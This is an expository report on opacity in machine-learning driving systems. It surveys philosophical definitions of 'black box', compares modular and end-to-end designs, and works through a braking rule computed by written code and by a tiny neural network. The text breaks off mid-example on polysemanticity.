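# Black box machine learning in safety-critical systems: opacity, readable code and the explanation of driving decisions

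## How a self-driving system turns sensor data into a driving decision

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. The software consists of written code, trained components or, in most systems, both. Engineers write code instruction by instruction, and each instruction has a purpose that someone can state. Trained components get their behaviour from data. Engineers choose a component's general form, and an automatic procedure then fits it to examples. Trained components have a reputation as black boxes, which roughly means that people can observe their inputs and outputs but do not understand what happens in between.

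A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Examples include an airliner's flight-control software, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the elevators and rudder, and an infusion pump's software, which sets the rate at which a drug enters a patient's vein. Driving systems are also safety-critical. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 grades hazards from A (lowest) to D (highest), as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) explain in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, point out that nobody can list every situation a car may meet, so nobody can test a driving model in all of them. They want explanations of driving decisions partly as a fallback for the situations that testing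 misses.

### One moment in a modular system

Suppose a car on a city street is catching up with a cyclist near the right-hand edge of the lane. If the car has a modular system, separate pieces of software handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its output to the next. This was the dominant design for more than two decades, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). The system takes in camera images, radar echoes and distance measurements from lidar, a laser scanner. Localisation software compares these with a stored map to work out where the car is.

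Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects. In the Uber system described in *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2019), the cyclist's entry on that list is a handful of numbers giving a bounding box, position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of turn. A typical tracker updates the entry ten times a second. A neural network, the most common type of trained component, normally finds the cyclist in the camera image, because rules that tell a cyclist from a signpost by the brightness of pixels are extremely hard to write by hand.

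Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Written code can do this by assuming that she keeps her present speed and direction. Chou and colleagues report that most trackers of the time used that assumption or one nearly as simple, and that it fails over longer periods because people ride around obstacles and follow the road. Their replacement combines written code with a neural network. The code draws a picture of the scene from above, 300 pixels square, with lanes, crosswalks and other road users in different colours, and the network converts the picture into a series of future positions. The robotaxi company Zoox also uses a trained component for prediction. According to The Robot Report, it produces a set of possible paths for each road user, each with a probability, reaching about eight seconds ahead and recalculated every tenth of a second.

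The planner decides what the car itself will do. Its output is a trajectory, meaning a path together with its timing. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, published a planner, PDM-Closed, that consists entirely of written code. It starts from a formula for following whatever is ahead in the lane:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)ᵟ − (s₀/s)²]

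Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the cyclist and s₀ a safety margin. Engineers set a (the acceleration limit), v₀, s₀ and the exponent δ by hand. On an empty road the last term is zero, and the car accelerates towards v₀. If the car is at v₀ and the gap is twice the safety margin, the bracket comes to 1 − 1 − ¼, so the car slows at a quarter of a. At the same speed, with the gap equal to the margin, it slows at a.

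PDM-Closed generates fifteen candidate trajectories by applying the formula at five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, on each of three lines: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side of it. The code simulates four seconds of each candidate while moving the cyclist forward at constant velocity, scores the results for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and selects the candidate with the highest score. A fast candidate on the right-hand line would hit the cyclist and score badly, and the code might select a slower one on the left instead.

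Dauner and colleagues compared rule-based and trained planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic that gives the planner an error-free list of objects. With traffic that reacts to the car, a rule-based planner scored 92 out of 100, and the best purely trained planner in their comparison scored 72. The gap has since nearly closed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) lists a trained planner at 90.6 on the same test. The industry standard for planning was still rule-based in 2021, according to *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021). Trained planners are now common.

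Control converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. This stage is usually written code, often a textbook method from control engineering.

Because each stage produces readable output, engineers can often find the stage where a decision went wrong. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox confirmed the root cause three days later, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, places it in the prediction stage. At speeds above 40 mph, if another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep moving. The planner then chose a path based on that wrong prediction. The case also illustrates a weakness of modular systems that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe,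 which is that an error in one stage passes to the next. The filing identifies the stage at fault but doesn't explain the misplaced confidence, which would require looking inside the trained predictor.

### Neural networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The steps form layers, and the results of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a driving network, the first inputs are typically pixel values, and the final outputs might be the probability that a patch of the image contains a cyclist, or a steering angle. The weights determine what the network computes, so the same arrangement of layers with different weights could recognise faces.

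Training sets the weights. An early system from the chipmaker Nvidia is small enough to show the whole procedure. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded about 72 hours of people driving, and stored the camera images together with the driver's steering at each moment. For every image the network calculated a steering command, and the training program compared it with the human one. The quantity to make small was

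error = average over all images of (network's steering − driver's steering)²

A method called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower this error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process with more images until the network's steering comes close to the driver's. Recordings of competent driving contain few examples of a car drifting out of its lane, so the team added shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

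The network had about 250,000 adjustable numbers, and no engineer picked any of their values. An expert can describe the layers of such a model and why they are arranged that way, but the learned values, according to Zablocki and colleagues, are yet to be explained.

Recordings of human driving contain few examples of rare dangers, which limits what a model can learn by copying human drivers. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second phase that developers now commonly add, called reinforcement learning. In this phase, the model drives through difficult situations, many of them simulated, and training adjusts its weights to increase a reward for safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. The weights then no longer reflect human driving alone, so "a human driver would have done the same" is a weaker explanation of any particular manoeuvre.

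### End-to-end models

Nvidia's network was an early end-to-end model, meaning one network, or several trained jointly, that maps sensor data to a trajectory or control commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now build such systems, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports. Their appeal is that joint training uses the error in the final driving command to adjust every part of the model, so the internal signals come to suit the driving task. In a modular system, engineers decide what perception passes to the planner, and they may leave out something it needs, such as a cyclist's glance over her shoulder.

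This design removes the intermediate outputs. In its purest form, the model takes in images of the cyclist and produces steering and braking commands, with no object list where an engineer could look for her, no forecast of her path and no set of scored candidates. The network may well contain information about her, but it would be spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers. Bojarski and colleagues intended the early layers of their network to extract features from the image and the later ones to act as the steering controller, but found that training all the layers together left no clear boundary between the two.

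Many end-to-end models have more internal structure than this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, says the term "end-to-end" has too many meanings and argues that such systems can keep internal structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some methods omit perception and prediction as separate steps, while others train the model to detect objects or forecast occupied space as side tasks, partly to make it easier to interpret.

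Look's experiment shows how useful those extra outputs can be. He took UniAD, an end-to-end research model that still produces detected objects, forecasts and a map of the drivable area, and replaced only its trained planner with sixteen written ones. He tested all seventeen planners in a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best of the written planners completed the route using the same perception network, and Look concludes that UniAD's planner caused those 31 crashes. That seems right, though two cars on different paths soon receive different images. The cause of the other 151 crashes remains undetermined. Seven of the sixteen written planners scored below UniAD's.

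However, such outputs can be misleading when read as reasons for a driving decision. UniAD's trained planner works from the internal features of the earlier modules, not only from the object list that a person would inspect, so a cyclist can appear on the list and still have had little influence on the trajectory.

### The rule-based backup

Developers often add a layer of written code that can overrule the planner. The simplest form is emergency braking. PDM-Closed replaces its best trajectory with a hard stop if it predicts a collision within two seconds. The open-source driving software Autoware has a separate emergency braking module. According to Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking*, the module predicts the car's path, collects obstacles from the sensor data or from the list of predicted objects, estimates the speed of the closest one, checks for a collision and, if necessary,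 sends the stop signal.

Vitelli and colleagues built a more elaborate backup around a trained planner. Their code checks each planned trajectory for physical feasibility, legality (red lights, stop signs, right of way, leaving the road) and likely collisions. If a trajectory fails, the code generates alternatives, including emergency stops, and picks the acceptable one closest to the original plan. In simulation, this cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles, but raised the number of times the car lagged well behind the human driver's pace from 213.9 to 277 per thousand miles. The team later used the system to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco.

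This kind of backup has readable rules, but it applies them to the output of the rest of the system. If perception mistakes a shadow for a cyclist, even a correctly written collision check will brake for the shadow. Zoox reduces this dependence by giving its collision check separate perception and algorithms, according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). But a second perception system can also make mistakes, and a false alarm from either one may cause a sudden stop.

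When a car brakes for a cyclist who isn't there, the passenger sees an empty road and wants a short explanation. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) lists developers, regulators and insurers among the others who may want one, and these groups need different amounts of detail. In a modular system, an engineer might find the imaginary cyclist on the object list, but would still have to work out why the network put her there. An end-to-end model may have no such list, so its braking may be harder to explain. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma, founder of the driverless-taxi company nuTonomy, described such a model as an algorithm trained on examples of safe driving "whose output is a fairly inscrutable function".

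## What it means to call a system a black box

The term "black box" became popular through radar research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War, where amplifiers, filters and other parts came in black-speckled housings. An engineer who wired one into a circuit needed to know what went in and what came out, and could ignore the rest. But when people call a neural network a black box, they usually mean that engineers can't explain its output, even though they want to know what happens inside and may have every weight on file. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions to cover that situation, and some ordinary systems count as black boxes under one definition but not another.

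### Inputs and outputs only

Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, put the engineer's idea into mathematical form to find out what a purely external description can and cannot do. Each kind of stimulus and response has a channel between the box and its surroundings, and a general formula links the response to the stimulus, though the two need not be proportional. Bunge worked through examples of a box that transmits the stimulus perfectly, one that damps it and one that amplifies it. He called the theory superficial because it ignores the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli and responses, which is also why it applies to machines, animals and societies.

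A description of a system's inputs and outputs can be very good for predicting its behaviour, but it is much worse at revealing the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements can give an electrical network the same external behaviour. Suppose a car has slowed for a cyclist in each of a thousand tests. The software may have measured the distance to the cyclist, or responded to the yellow jacket that every test rider happened to wear. The results are consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart would require a test with a rider in different clothing, such as a dark coat.

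A system can be treated as a black box even when its inner workings are neither secret nor hard to understand. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, gives the example of a city that produces pollution. Someone estimating the city's carbon dioxide emissions only needs to know how much fuel enters it, and tracing each delivery to a particular building would only complicate the calculation. A regulator who counts crashes per million miles, even one who has the manufacturer's code, likewise treats the car as a black box.

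In discussions of AI, calling a system a black box usually means that someone doesn't know how it works and would like to. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines a black box as something whose inner mechanisms the observer does not know, and adds that the problem varies with the observer's sophistication. By this definition, the term partly describes what the observer knows.

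### What the person does not know

The most influential definition of this kind comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if the process has any epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) If E is the set of relevant elements and K is the set of things X knows at t, then

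the process is opaque to X at t if and only if E is not a subset of K

This standard is strict, since one missing element is enough for opacity. Humphreys says readers can construct their own definitions of partial and full opacity. Full opacity would presumably mean that E and K have no member in common.

He also defines a stronger property. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant. A modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to follow, but people can check the sum afterwards from the code and the logs. Some programs,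 however, are so long and complex that checking them line by line would take longer than a human lifetime.

Whether a process is opaque to someone depends on which of its elements count as relevant, and Humphreys says this varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, he notes, one reader may need a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds the step too trivial to include. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, tries to be more specific. An element, such as a step in turning inputs into outputs, is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the final output. Zednik's wording also requires that the person already know the element. Taken literally, that would make opacity impossible, because nobody could fail to know a relevant element. The definition works if relevant elements are the ones a person could use in an explanation once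 she knew them.

Zednik uses this idea to argue that no system is opaque in itself. The same event in a computer has a physical explanation in terms of magnetised hardware, a mathematical one in terms of binary strings, and sometimes a rational one, in which the string represents a goal. He regards all of these as legitimate, but what someone has to learn before a system stops being opaque to them depends on what they can follow and what they are trying to do. For many people, he says, the weights are the wrong kind of element to learn about.

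He illustrates the differences with software that estimates the risk of a bank loan, using a classification of roles by Tomsett and colleagues. A teller types in the applicant's details and receives the result. A back-office employee decides on the loan. The applicant is the subject of the decision, and earlier borrowers supplied the training data. Creators build and maintain the software, and examiners check that it is safe and legal. The teller can do her job if she knows what sort of value belongs in the income field and which output to pass on, but an engineer improving the software needs to find and change the steps that turn the input into the output.

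A robotaxi has similar roles. The passenger enters a destination, the cyclist ahead is subject to the car's decisions without having asked for anything, and a crash investigator is an examiner. "The car braked because it detected a bicycle" may be all the passenger wants to know. The same explanation would be of almost no use to an investigator who can see that there was no bicycle, because she wants to know why the software detected one.

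Opacity is still a matter of fact, even though it depends on the person and the question. A particular person either can or can't answer a particular question about the system. If nobody can, the system is opaque to everyone who asks that question.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

Humphreys's definition identifies who lacks knowledge of a system, but not why. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons for opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Companies and governments may keep a system secret, people may lack the technical training to understand it, or the opacity may arise from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Burrell describes this last form as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".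 Training selects whatever combination of weights reduces the error, whether or not it matches an idea that people have a word for.

These causes have different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching or help from an engineer can partly make up for a lack of training. Neither helps an expert who already has the weights. A robotaxi passenger typically faces all three causes, whereas an outside expert who signs a confidentiality agreement and receives the complete software faces only the third.

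Other causes don't fit neatly into this scheme. Wetzel and colleagues point out that a person may not know the input data, or may not understand it well enough. Even a fully legible driving program can puzzle an engineer who doesn't realise that one camera was sending a frozen image.

### Transparency of a model, a program and a single run

Several authors define transparency and treat opacity as its absence. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency, which Creel discusses in detail. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the parameters, could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means that researchers understand how the training algorithm reaches its result.

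The car-following formula in the rule-based planner PDM-Closed is simulatable because a person can work out the acceleration with a pocket calculator. It is also more or less decomposable, since s₀ is a safety margin and v₀ a target speed, although the exponent δ is harder to put into words. Nvidia's early driving network had about 250,000 weights. Reading each weight once, at one per second, would take nearly three days, and calculating an output by hand would take longer because the network applies many of the weights repeatedly to different parts of the image. A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable. A person can work through a network with twenty weights by hand in a few minutes and may still have no idea what a particular weight is for.

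Creel argues that working through a calculation from one input to one output shows very little about the rest of the program. The easiest path to follow might be the one where the program fails immediately and prints an error message, and nobody would call the whole program transparent because they could follow that path. Nor can anyone trace every path, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Creel concludes that to understand the whole program, a person needs a map of its parts and how they interact. She is right about whole programs, but someone investigating a crash usually cares about one path, and Creel accepts that it is reasonable to treat the transparency of a single path separately.

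Kathleen Creel's "Transparency in Complex Computational Systems" distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. A person can have any of these without the others.

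Creel's example from cosmology shows how someone can know an algorithm without knowing what the code does with it. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, implemented the same mathematical model in two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. The scientists knew what the packages were supposed to calculate, but the code was calculating something slightly different.

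Neural networks tend to have the opposite problem. An expert with the weights and an input image could in principle trace the response of every unit in a small network, and so in one sense would know how the code works. Creel says the expert still wouldn't know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. The rule the network follows, if there is one that people could state, remains unknown. Written programs can also lose their functional transparency through kludges, which are local fixes that make a program work without any principled reason. Creel cites climate models, which are built up piece by piece and collect many such fixes.

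Run transparency matters when the fault lies outside the code. On telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. An engineer can't find this error by reading the program, because the program is correct. She has to know what happened to the hardware on that flight.

### The other black box

In aviation, a black box is a protected crash recorder that stores instrument readings and cockpit sound so investigators can reconstruct an accident. Cars have simpler recorders that people often call black boxes too. This meaning is almost the opposite of the one in machine learning, since people install a recorder to find out what happened. A headline about "the black box in a self-driving car" could refer to either, and an ordinary crash recorder doesn't make the car's neural network less opaque.

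A recorder that saved every sensor reading, weight and intermediate number would come close to complete run transparency, but it might still not reveal the reason for a decision. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. He said it would provide only "a mountain of computer tape", and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. An investigator with a full recording of a driving network has the same difficulty. She can establish that a certain unit had the value 0.83 at the moment of braking, but she can't tell from this whether the network had mistaken a shadow for a cyclist. Engineers can also use the recording to replay the moment with a changed input, for example with the shadow removed, which may bring them closer to the reason than the original numbers do.

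People can also know a system's general principles without knowing why it made a particular decision. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, finds this gap in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training language models to follow a written list of principles. Publishing the list lets people examine and debate the rules meant to govern the model, but Abiri argues that it does little to explain any specific decision. Similarly, if a carmaker published the exact reward it used in reinforcement learning, the public would know that training had favoured wide safety margins but still not know why a car had stopped at a particular empty crossing.

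### How the weights came about

The training process can be opaque as well as the finished system. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that opacity in training deserves separate treatment. They distinguish prediction opacity, where people don't know what real-world patterns the trained network encodes, from learning opacity, where people don't understand how the weights develop during training or the phenomena that appear along the way.

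Even the network's designers, who have full access to the training process, face learning opacity. They know the basic procedure, a long series of small steps that each move the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Creel writes that we know how the learning algorithm works, whereas Lipton says that researchers do not understand it. They can both be right, because researchers know the rule for a single step but are often surprised by what many thousands of steps produce. Stein and Raidl mention several phenomena that researchers are still trying to explain. One is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early on but only much later, and quite suddenly, starts to do well on new ones. Another is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the random errors in its training data yet still predicts new cases well.

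Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. First, the result is sensitive to the initial weights, so a small difference at the start may grow into a large one. They compare this with a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny nudge decides which side it rolls down. Second, training involves feedback, because each step changes the weights on which the direction of the next step depends. Third, the result is sensitive to the training data. These properties are fundamental to how networks learn, and removing them would mean a very different kind of learning, so they conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

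The argument is more convincing for the exact values of the weights than for the general course of training. Two training runs that begin with different random weights often produce networks that perform about equally well, so some large-scale results are predictable even when the details aren't. Stein and Raidl deliberately include both levels in their definition. They consider only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. They leave out reinforcement learning, though the feedback there is probably stronger, because the model's own driving determines which situations it learns from.

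In the Zoox collision in Las Vegas, the software wrongly predicted that a creeping car would keep moving. An engineer might ask which features of the scene led the trained model to that prediction. She might also ask how training produced a model with that weakness. She could conceivably answer the question about training (perhaps there were too few recordings of cars that creep out and stop) and correct the fault with new data, without ever working out what the network had calculated that day. Stein and Raidl expect a better understanding of learning to help with prediction opacity too, since the trained network is a direct product of the learning process. That is plausible, but an engineer could know exactly how a weight got its value and still have no idea what it contributes to a braking command.

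### Four test cases

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see in specific cases:

- **A secret rule.** A manufacturer's emergency brake depends on one line of code, which applies full braking if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. The manufacturer keeps the line confidential.
- **Published weights.** A company puts all the weights of its driving network online.
- **A very long program.** Engineers wrote every line of a driving program by hand, but it is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime.
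- **A puzzled passenger.** The maker of a car understands its software completely, and the passenger doesn't understand it at all.

Bunge's definition doesn't distinguish between the four systems, because anyone can choose to study any of them from the outside. The other definitions give different results.

| Case | Humphreys | Burrell | Lipton | Creel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | Opaque to outsiders | Opaque, through secrecy | Transparent | Set aside |
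| Published weights | Depends on which elements are relevant | Opaque, through the form and scale of machine learning | Not transparent | Traceable if small, but the learned algorithm is unknown |
| Very long program | Opaque, probably essentially | No clear match | Not simulatable, perhaps decomposable | Code opaque, algorithm perhaps known |
| Puzzled passenger | Opaque to the passenger only | Opaque, through lack of training | Transparent | Set aside |

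These accounts differ most on the secret rule. To a member of the public, the emergency brake is in practice a black box. By Lipton's criteria it is about as transparent as a model can be, since anyone who had the rule could apply it in her head. Creel explicitly excludes opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of skill, and deals only with opacity that troubles knowledgeable people. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about the brake and still disagree about whether it is opaque, because one is considering who has access to the rule and the other how hard it is to understand.

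Under Humphreys's definition, whether a network with published weights is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are the weights and the arithmetic, a patient enough reader of a small network could learn them all, and the network would no longer be opaque to her. If they are the patterns that the weights encode, publishing the weights changes very little. Zednik's version supports the second reading for most people, because a list of weights doesn't help them explain anything.

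Wetzel and colleagues describe a harder case, in which someone discovers which features of the world a network tracks and what every unit contributes, but the features match no category people use. For example, an internal signal might respond to bicycles, wet kerbs and one particular style of shop sign. An engineer could have a complete description of that signal and still not understand why it should affect the brakes. It is difficult to fit this case into a definition based on missing knowledge, because the engineer isn't missing any facts about the network. Wetzel and colleagues also warn against treating size as proof of opacity. Large networks sometimes learn fairly simple representations, and researchers have identified some of them.

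A very long program has no obvious place in Burrell's scheme. It isn't secret, its readers are experts, and it involves no machine learning, but nobody can read it all. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts systems on a spectrum from black box to transparent and observes that some technically transparent systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes. That is fair if the question is whether the program could ever do something dangerous, but too pessimistic if an engineer wants to know why a car braked at 14:02 and has a log of the two hundred lines that ran. She can read those in an afternoon, and the rest of the program may not matter.

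Lipton's criteria treat the puzzled passenger's case differently from Humphreys's and Zednik's. Under Lipton's, whether a model is simulatable depends on what "a human" can do, and here some human can simulate it. For Humphreys and Zednik, the car can be a black box to the passenger but not to the maker. This way of talking seems more useful because it directs attention to what would help. The passenger needs someone, or something, to pass on a small part of what the maker knows, rather than a simpler car.

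### A working definition

"Black box" is still a convenient name for a whole system whose inputs and outputs a person can observe but whose inner workings they don't know or don't understand. The term is too coarse for examining a single driving decision, which involves many operations, some of them easy to follow. This report calls each operation between the sensor input and the vehicle's action a decision step. It calls a decision step opaque to a person who can observe the step but cannot say why it produces this output rather than another.

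A step is opaque to a person only if she can observe it, which distinguishes opacity from secrecy at this level. The one-line braking rule is hidden from the public, and disclosure would completely solve that problem, but it would not make an opaque step clear. Opacity also depends on the person, so a step may be opaque to an investigator and clear to the engineer who wrote it.

The phrase "this output and not another" is there because people who ask about a decision usually have an alternative in mind. An investigator wants to know why the car braked instead of continuing. The phrase also means that reciting the arithmetic doesn't count as an explanation. Suppose the software brakes whenever a network puts the probability of a cyclist above 0.5, and the network outputs 0.83 for an image of an empty road. The comparison with 0.5 is not opaque, since any engineer can say that the car braked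 because 0.83 is larger, and that it would have continued at 0.4. But how the network turned the image into 0.83 may be opaque to the same engineer, even if she can repeat every multiplication.

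## Written code and trained networks compared on one braking decision

Suppose the car catching up with the cyclist must decide only whether to brake, using just two numbers: the gap to the cyclist in metres, and the closing speed, or how fast that gap is shrinking, in metres per second. A real planner has to handle far more, but this problem is small enough to solve with both written code and a neural network, and a reader can check every step of each on paper.

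### The same rule, computed twice

An engineer might write the rule like this:

```
time_to_contact = gap / closing_speed   # seconds until the car reaches the cyclist
if time_to_contact < 2:
    brake()
```

The text after the # is a comment for human readers, which the computer ignores. Tracing a program means going through it line by line with actual values. At a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the first line gives 1.8 seconds. That is less than 2, so the car brakes. At 25 m and the same speed, the result is 2.5 seconds, and the car doesn't brake.

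The network takes the same two numbers in larger units. Here d is the gap in tens of metres and v is the closing speed in tens of metres per second. Between the input and the output are two hidden units:

h₁ = 3v + d

h₂ = v + 2d

If either result is negative, the network replaces it with zero. The car brakes if h₁ − h₂ is greater than zero. These weights are invented, but training could arrive at something like them from recordings in which each moment carries the label "brake" or "don't brake". A trace of both systems looks like this:

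| Step | Gap 18 m | Gap 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Code: gap ÷ closing speed | 1.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Code: under 2 s? | Yes, brake | No |
| Network: h₁ | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Network: h₂ | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Network: h₁ − h₂ | 0.2, brake | −0.5, don't brake |

The agreement isn't a coincidence. As long as neither input is negative, neither hidden unit can be negative, so the replacement with zero never happens and ordinary algebra applies:

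h₁ − h₂ = (3v + d) − (v + 2d) = 2v − d

The network therefore brakes when d is less than 2v. If the car is getting closer, v is greater than zero, and dividing both sides by v gives d/v < 2. The tens cancel, so d/v is the gap divided by the closing speed, in seconds, and the condition is the same as the engineer's rule.

Neither hidden unit represents the time to contact, though. h₁ is the gap plus the distance by which it would shrink in three seconds, which no one would have a reason to calculate. A high h₁ favours braking, yet h₁ is higher at 25 m, where the car doesn't brake, than at 18 m, where it does. An engineer who watched only h₁ would probably misunderstand what the network was doing.

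Other pairs of units give the same result. For any a and b that aren't negative, the units (a + 2)v + bd and av + (b + 1)d also differ by exactly 2v − d. The example has a = 1 and b = 1. With a = 0 and b = 0, the units would be 2v and d, which are easy to interpret as the distance closed in two seconds and the gap. But training only reduces the error, and every network in this family makes the same errors, so reducing the error doesn't favor the pair that is easy to interpret.

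### What a stated purpose is good for

People can read and trace both systems. The network's trace is, if anything, shorter, since it involves only a few multiplications and a subtraction. But only the code has a step that someone put there for a stated purpose. A reader can use the name time_to_contact and the comment beside it to learn what the division is meant to achieve.

Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, used an even simpler program to explain source code to a jury in 2013. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for his testimony, shows a function called larger_of that returns the larger of two numbers. Each branch has a comment identifying the larger number. A juror who has never programmed can check that the comments are true.

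Being able to check the calculation against its purpose matters because the two can disagree, as they do in the two-second rule. If the cyclist is pulling away at 10 m/s, the closing speed is −10, and 18 divided by −10 is −1.8. This is less than 2, so the car brakes for a cyclist who is getting further away. An engineer who knows that the number is meant to be "seconds until the car reaches the cyclist" can see that a negative value makes no sense, and can add a condition to exclude it. The division also fails when the closing speed is zero.

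The network handles both cases correctly. When the cyclist pulls away at 10 m/s, h₁ comes to −1.2, which the network replaces with zero, and h₂ is 2.6, so the car doesn't brake. The network therefore does better than the written code on these inputs, but nobody would notice this from the weights without working through the cases. If the network had been wrong, no single weight, such as the 3 in h₁, would have been the mistake, because nobody intended any weight to have a particular value.

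When a rule's purpose is stated, people can also ask whether it is a good one. To lose a closing speed of s metres per second within a gap of g metres, a car must decelerate at s²/2g. When the two-second rule is about to trigger, g equals 2s, so the formula reduces to s/4. At 10 m/s the car must decelerate at 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. At 30 m/s it must decelerate at 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road and too much for a wet one. The rule therefore brakes too late at motorway speeds. The network has the same fault, but an engineer can make this criticism only after working through the algebra to find that the network applies a two-second limit.

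Names and comments are only claims about what the code does. Someone may change a formula without updating its comment, which is then worse than having no comment. Names and comments are useful because a reader can compare them with the code.

### Why the algebra fails in a large network

In the small network, algebra turned two meaningless units into a rule that people can understand. The same method doesn't work on a real driving network, even with great patience or a very fast computer, for several reasons.

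Replacing negative values with zero begins to matter if the network has a third unit, h₃ = v − 20, and brakes when h₁ − h₂ + h₃ is greater than zero. At closing speeds up to 20 m/s, h₃ is zero and the old rule applies. Above 20 m/s, the sum becomes 3v − d − 20. At 30 m/s, the car now brakes at any gap under 70 m, compared with 60 m under the old rule. The network therefore follows one of two formulas, depending on whether h₃ is greater than zero.

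Each additional unit can double the number of on/off patterns, and with it the number of formulas. Ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns, and 300 units allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With only two inputs, most of those patterns could never occur, but a camera image provides tens of thousands of inputs, enough to make all of them possible.

For any one image, the pattern of active units is fixed, so algebra can reduce the entire network, however large, to a single weighted sum. The sum has a separate term for every number in the image, which means 60,000 terms for a small colour image of 200 by 100 pixels. The formula may also stop being valid if the cyclist moves slightly and a few units switch on or off. The expression 2v − d was helpful because it had only two terms and both already had names. A term such as "0.0031 times the redness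 of pixel 14,207" is just as exact, but it does not help explain the braking decision.

Later driving models are even harder to understand because they have many millions of weights. A computer can easily handle that much arithmetic, but a person who wants to understand the result has to turn it into a manageable number of statements about cyclists, lanes and kerbs, and no general method of algebra does that.

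A single unit in a trained network often responds to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. This makes it difficult to skip the algebra and explain a decision by finding out what each unit responds to. Suppose one unit responds to bicycles, wet kerbs and shop signs. An engineer who saw it activate on an empty street might conclude that the network had wrongly detected a cyclist, when the unit was responding to a kerb. If she switched the unit off to prevent false alarms, the network might become worse at detecting bicycles.

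Units can end up with several meanings because a network may need to represent more features than it has units. Two units are enough to represent three features if each feature is a combination of values. Suppose the units can take negative values, and the network uses these combinations:

- Bicycle: first unit 1, second unit 0
- Wet kerb: first unit −0.5, second unit 0.87
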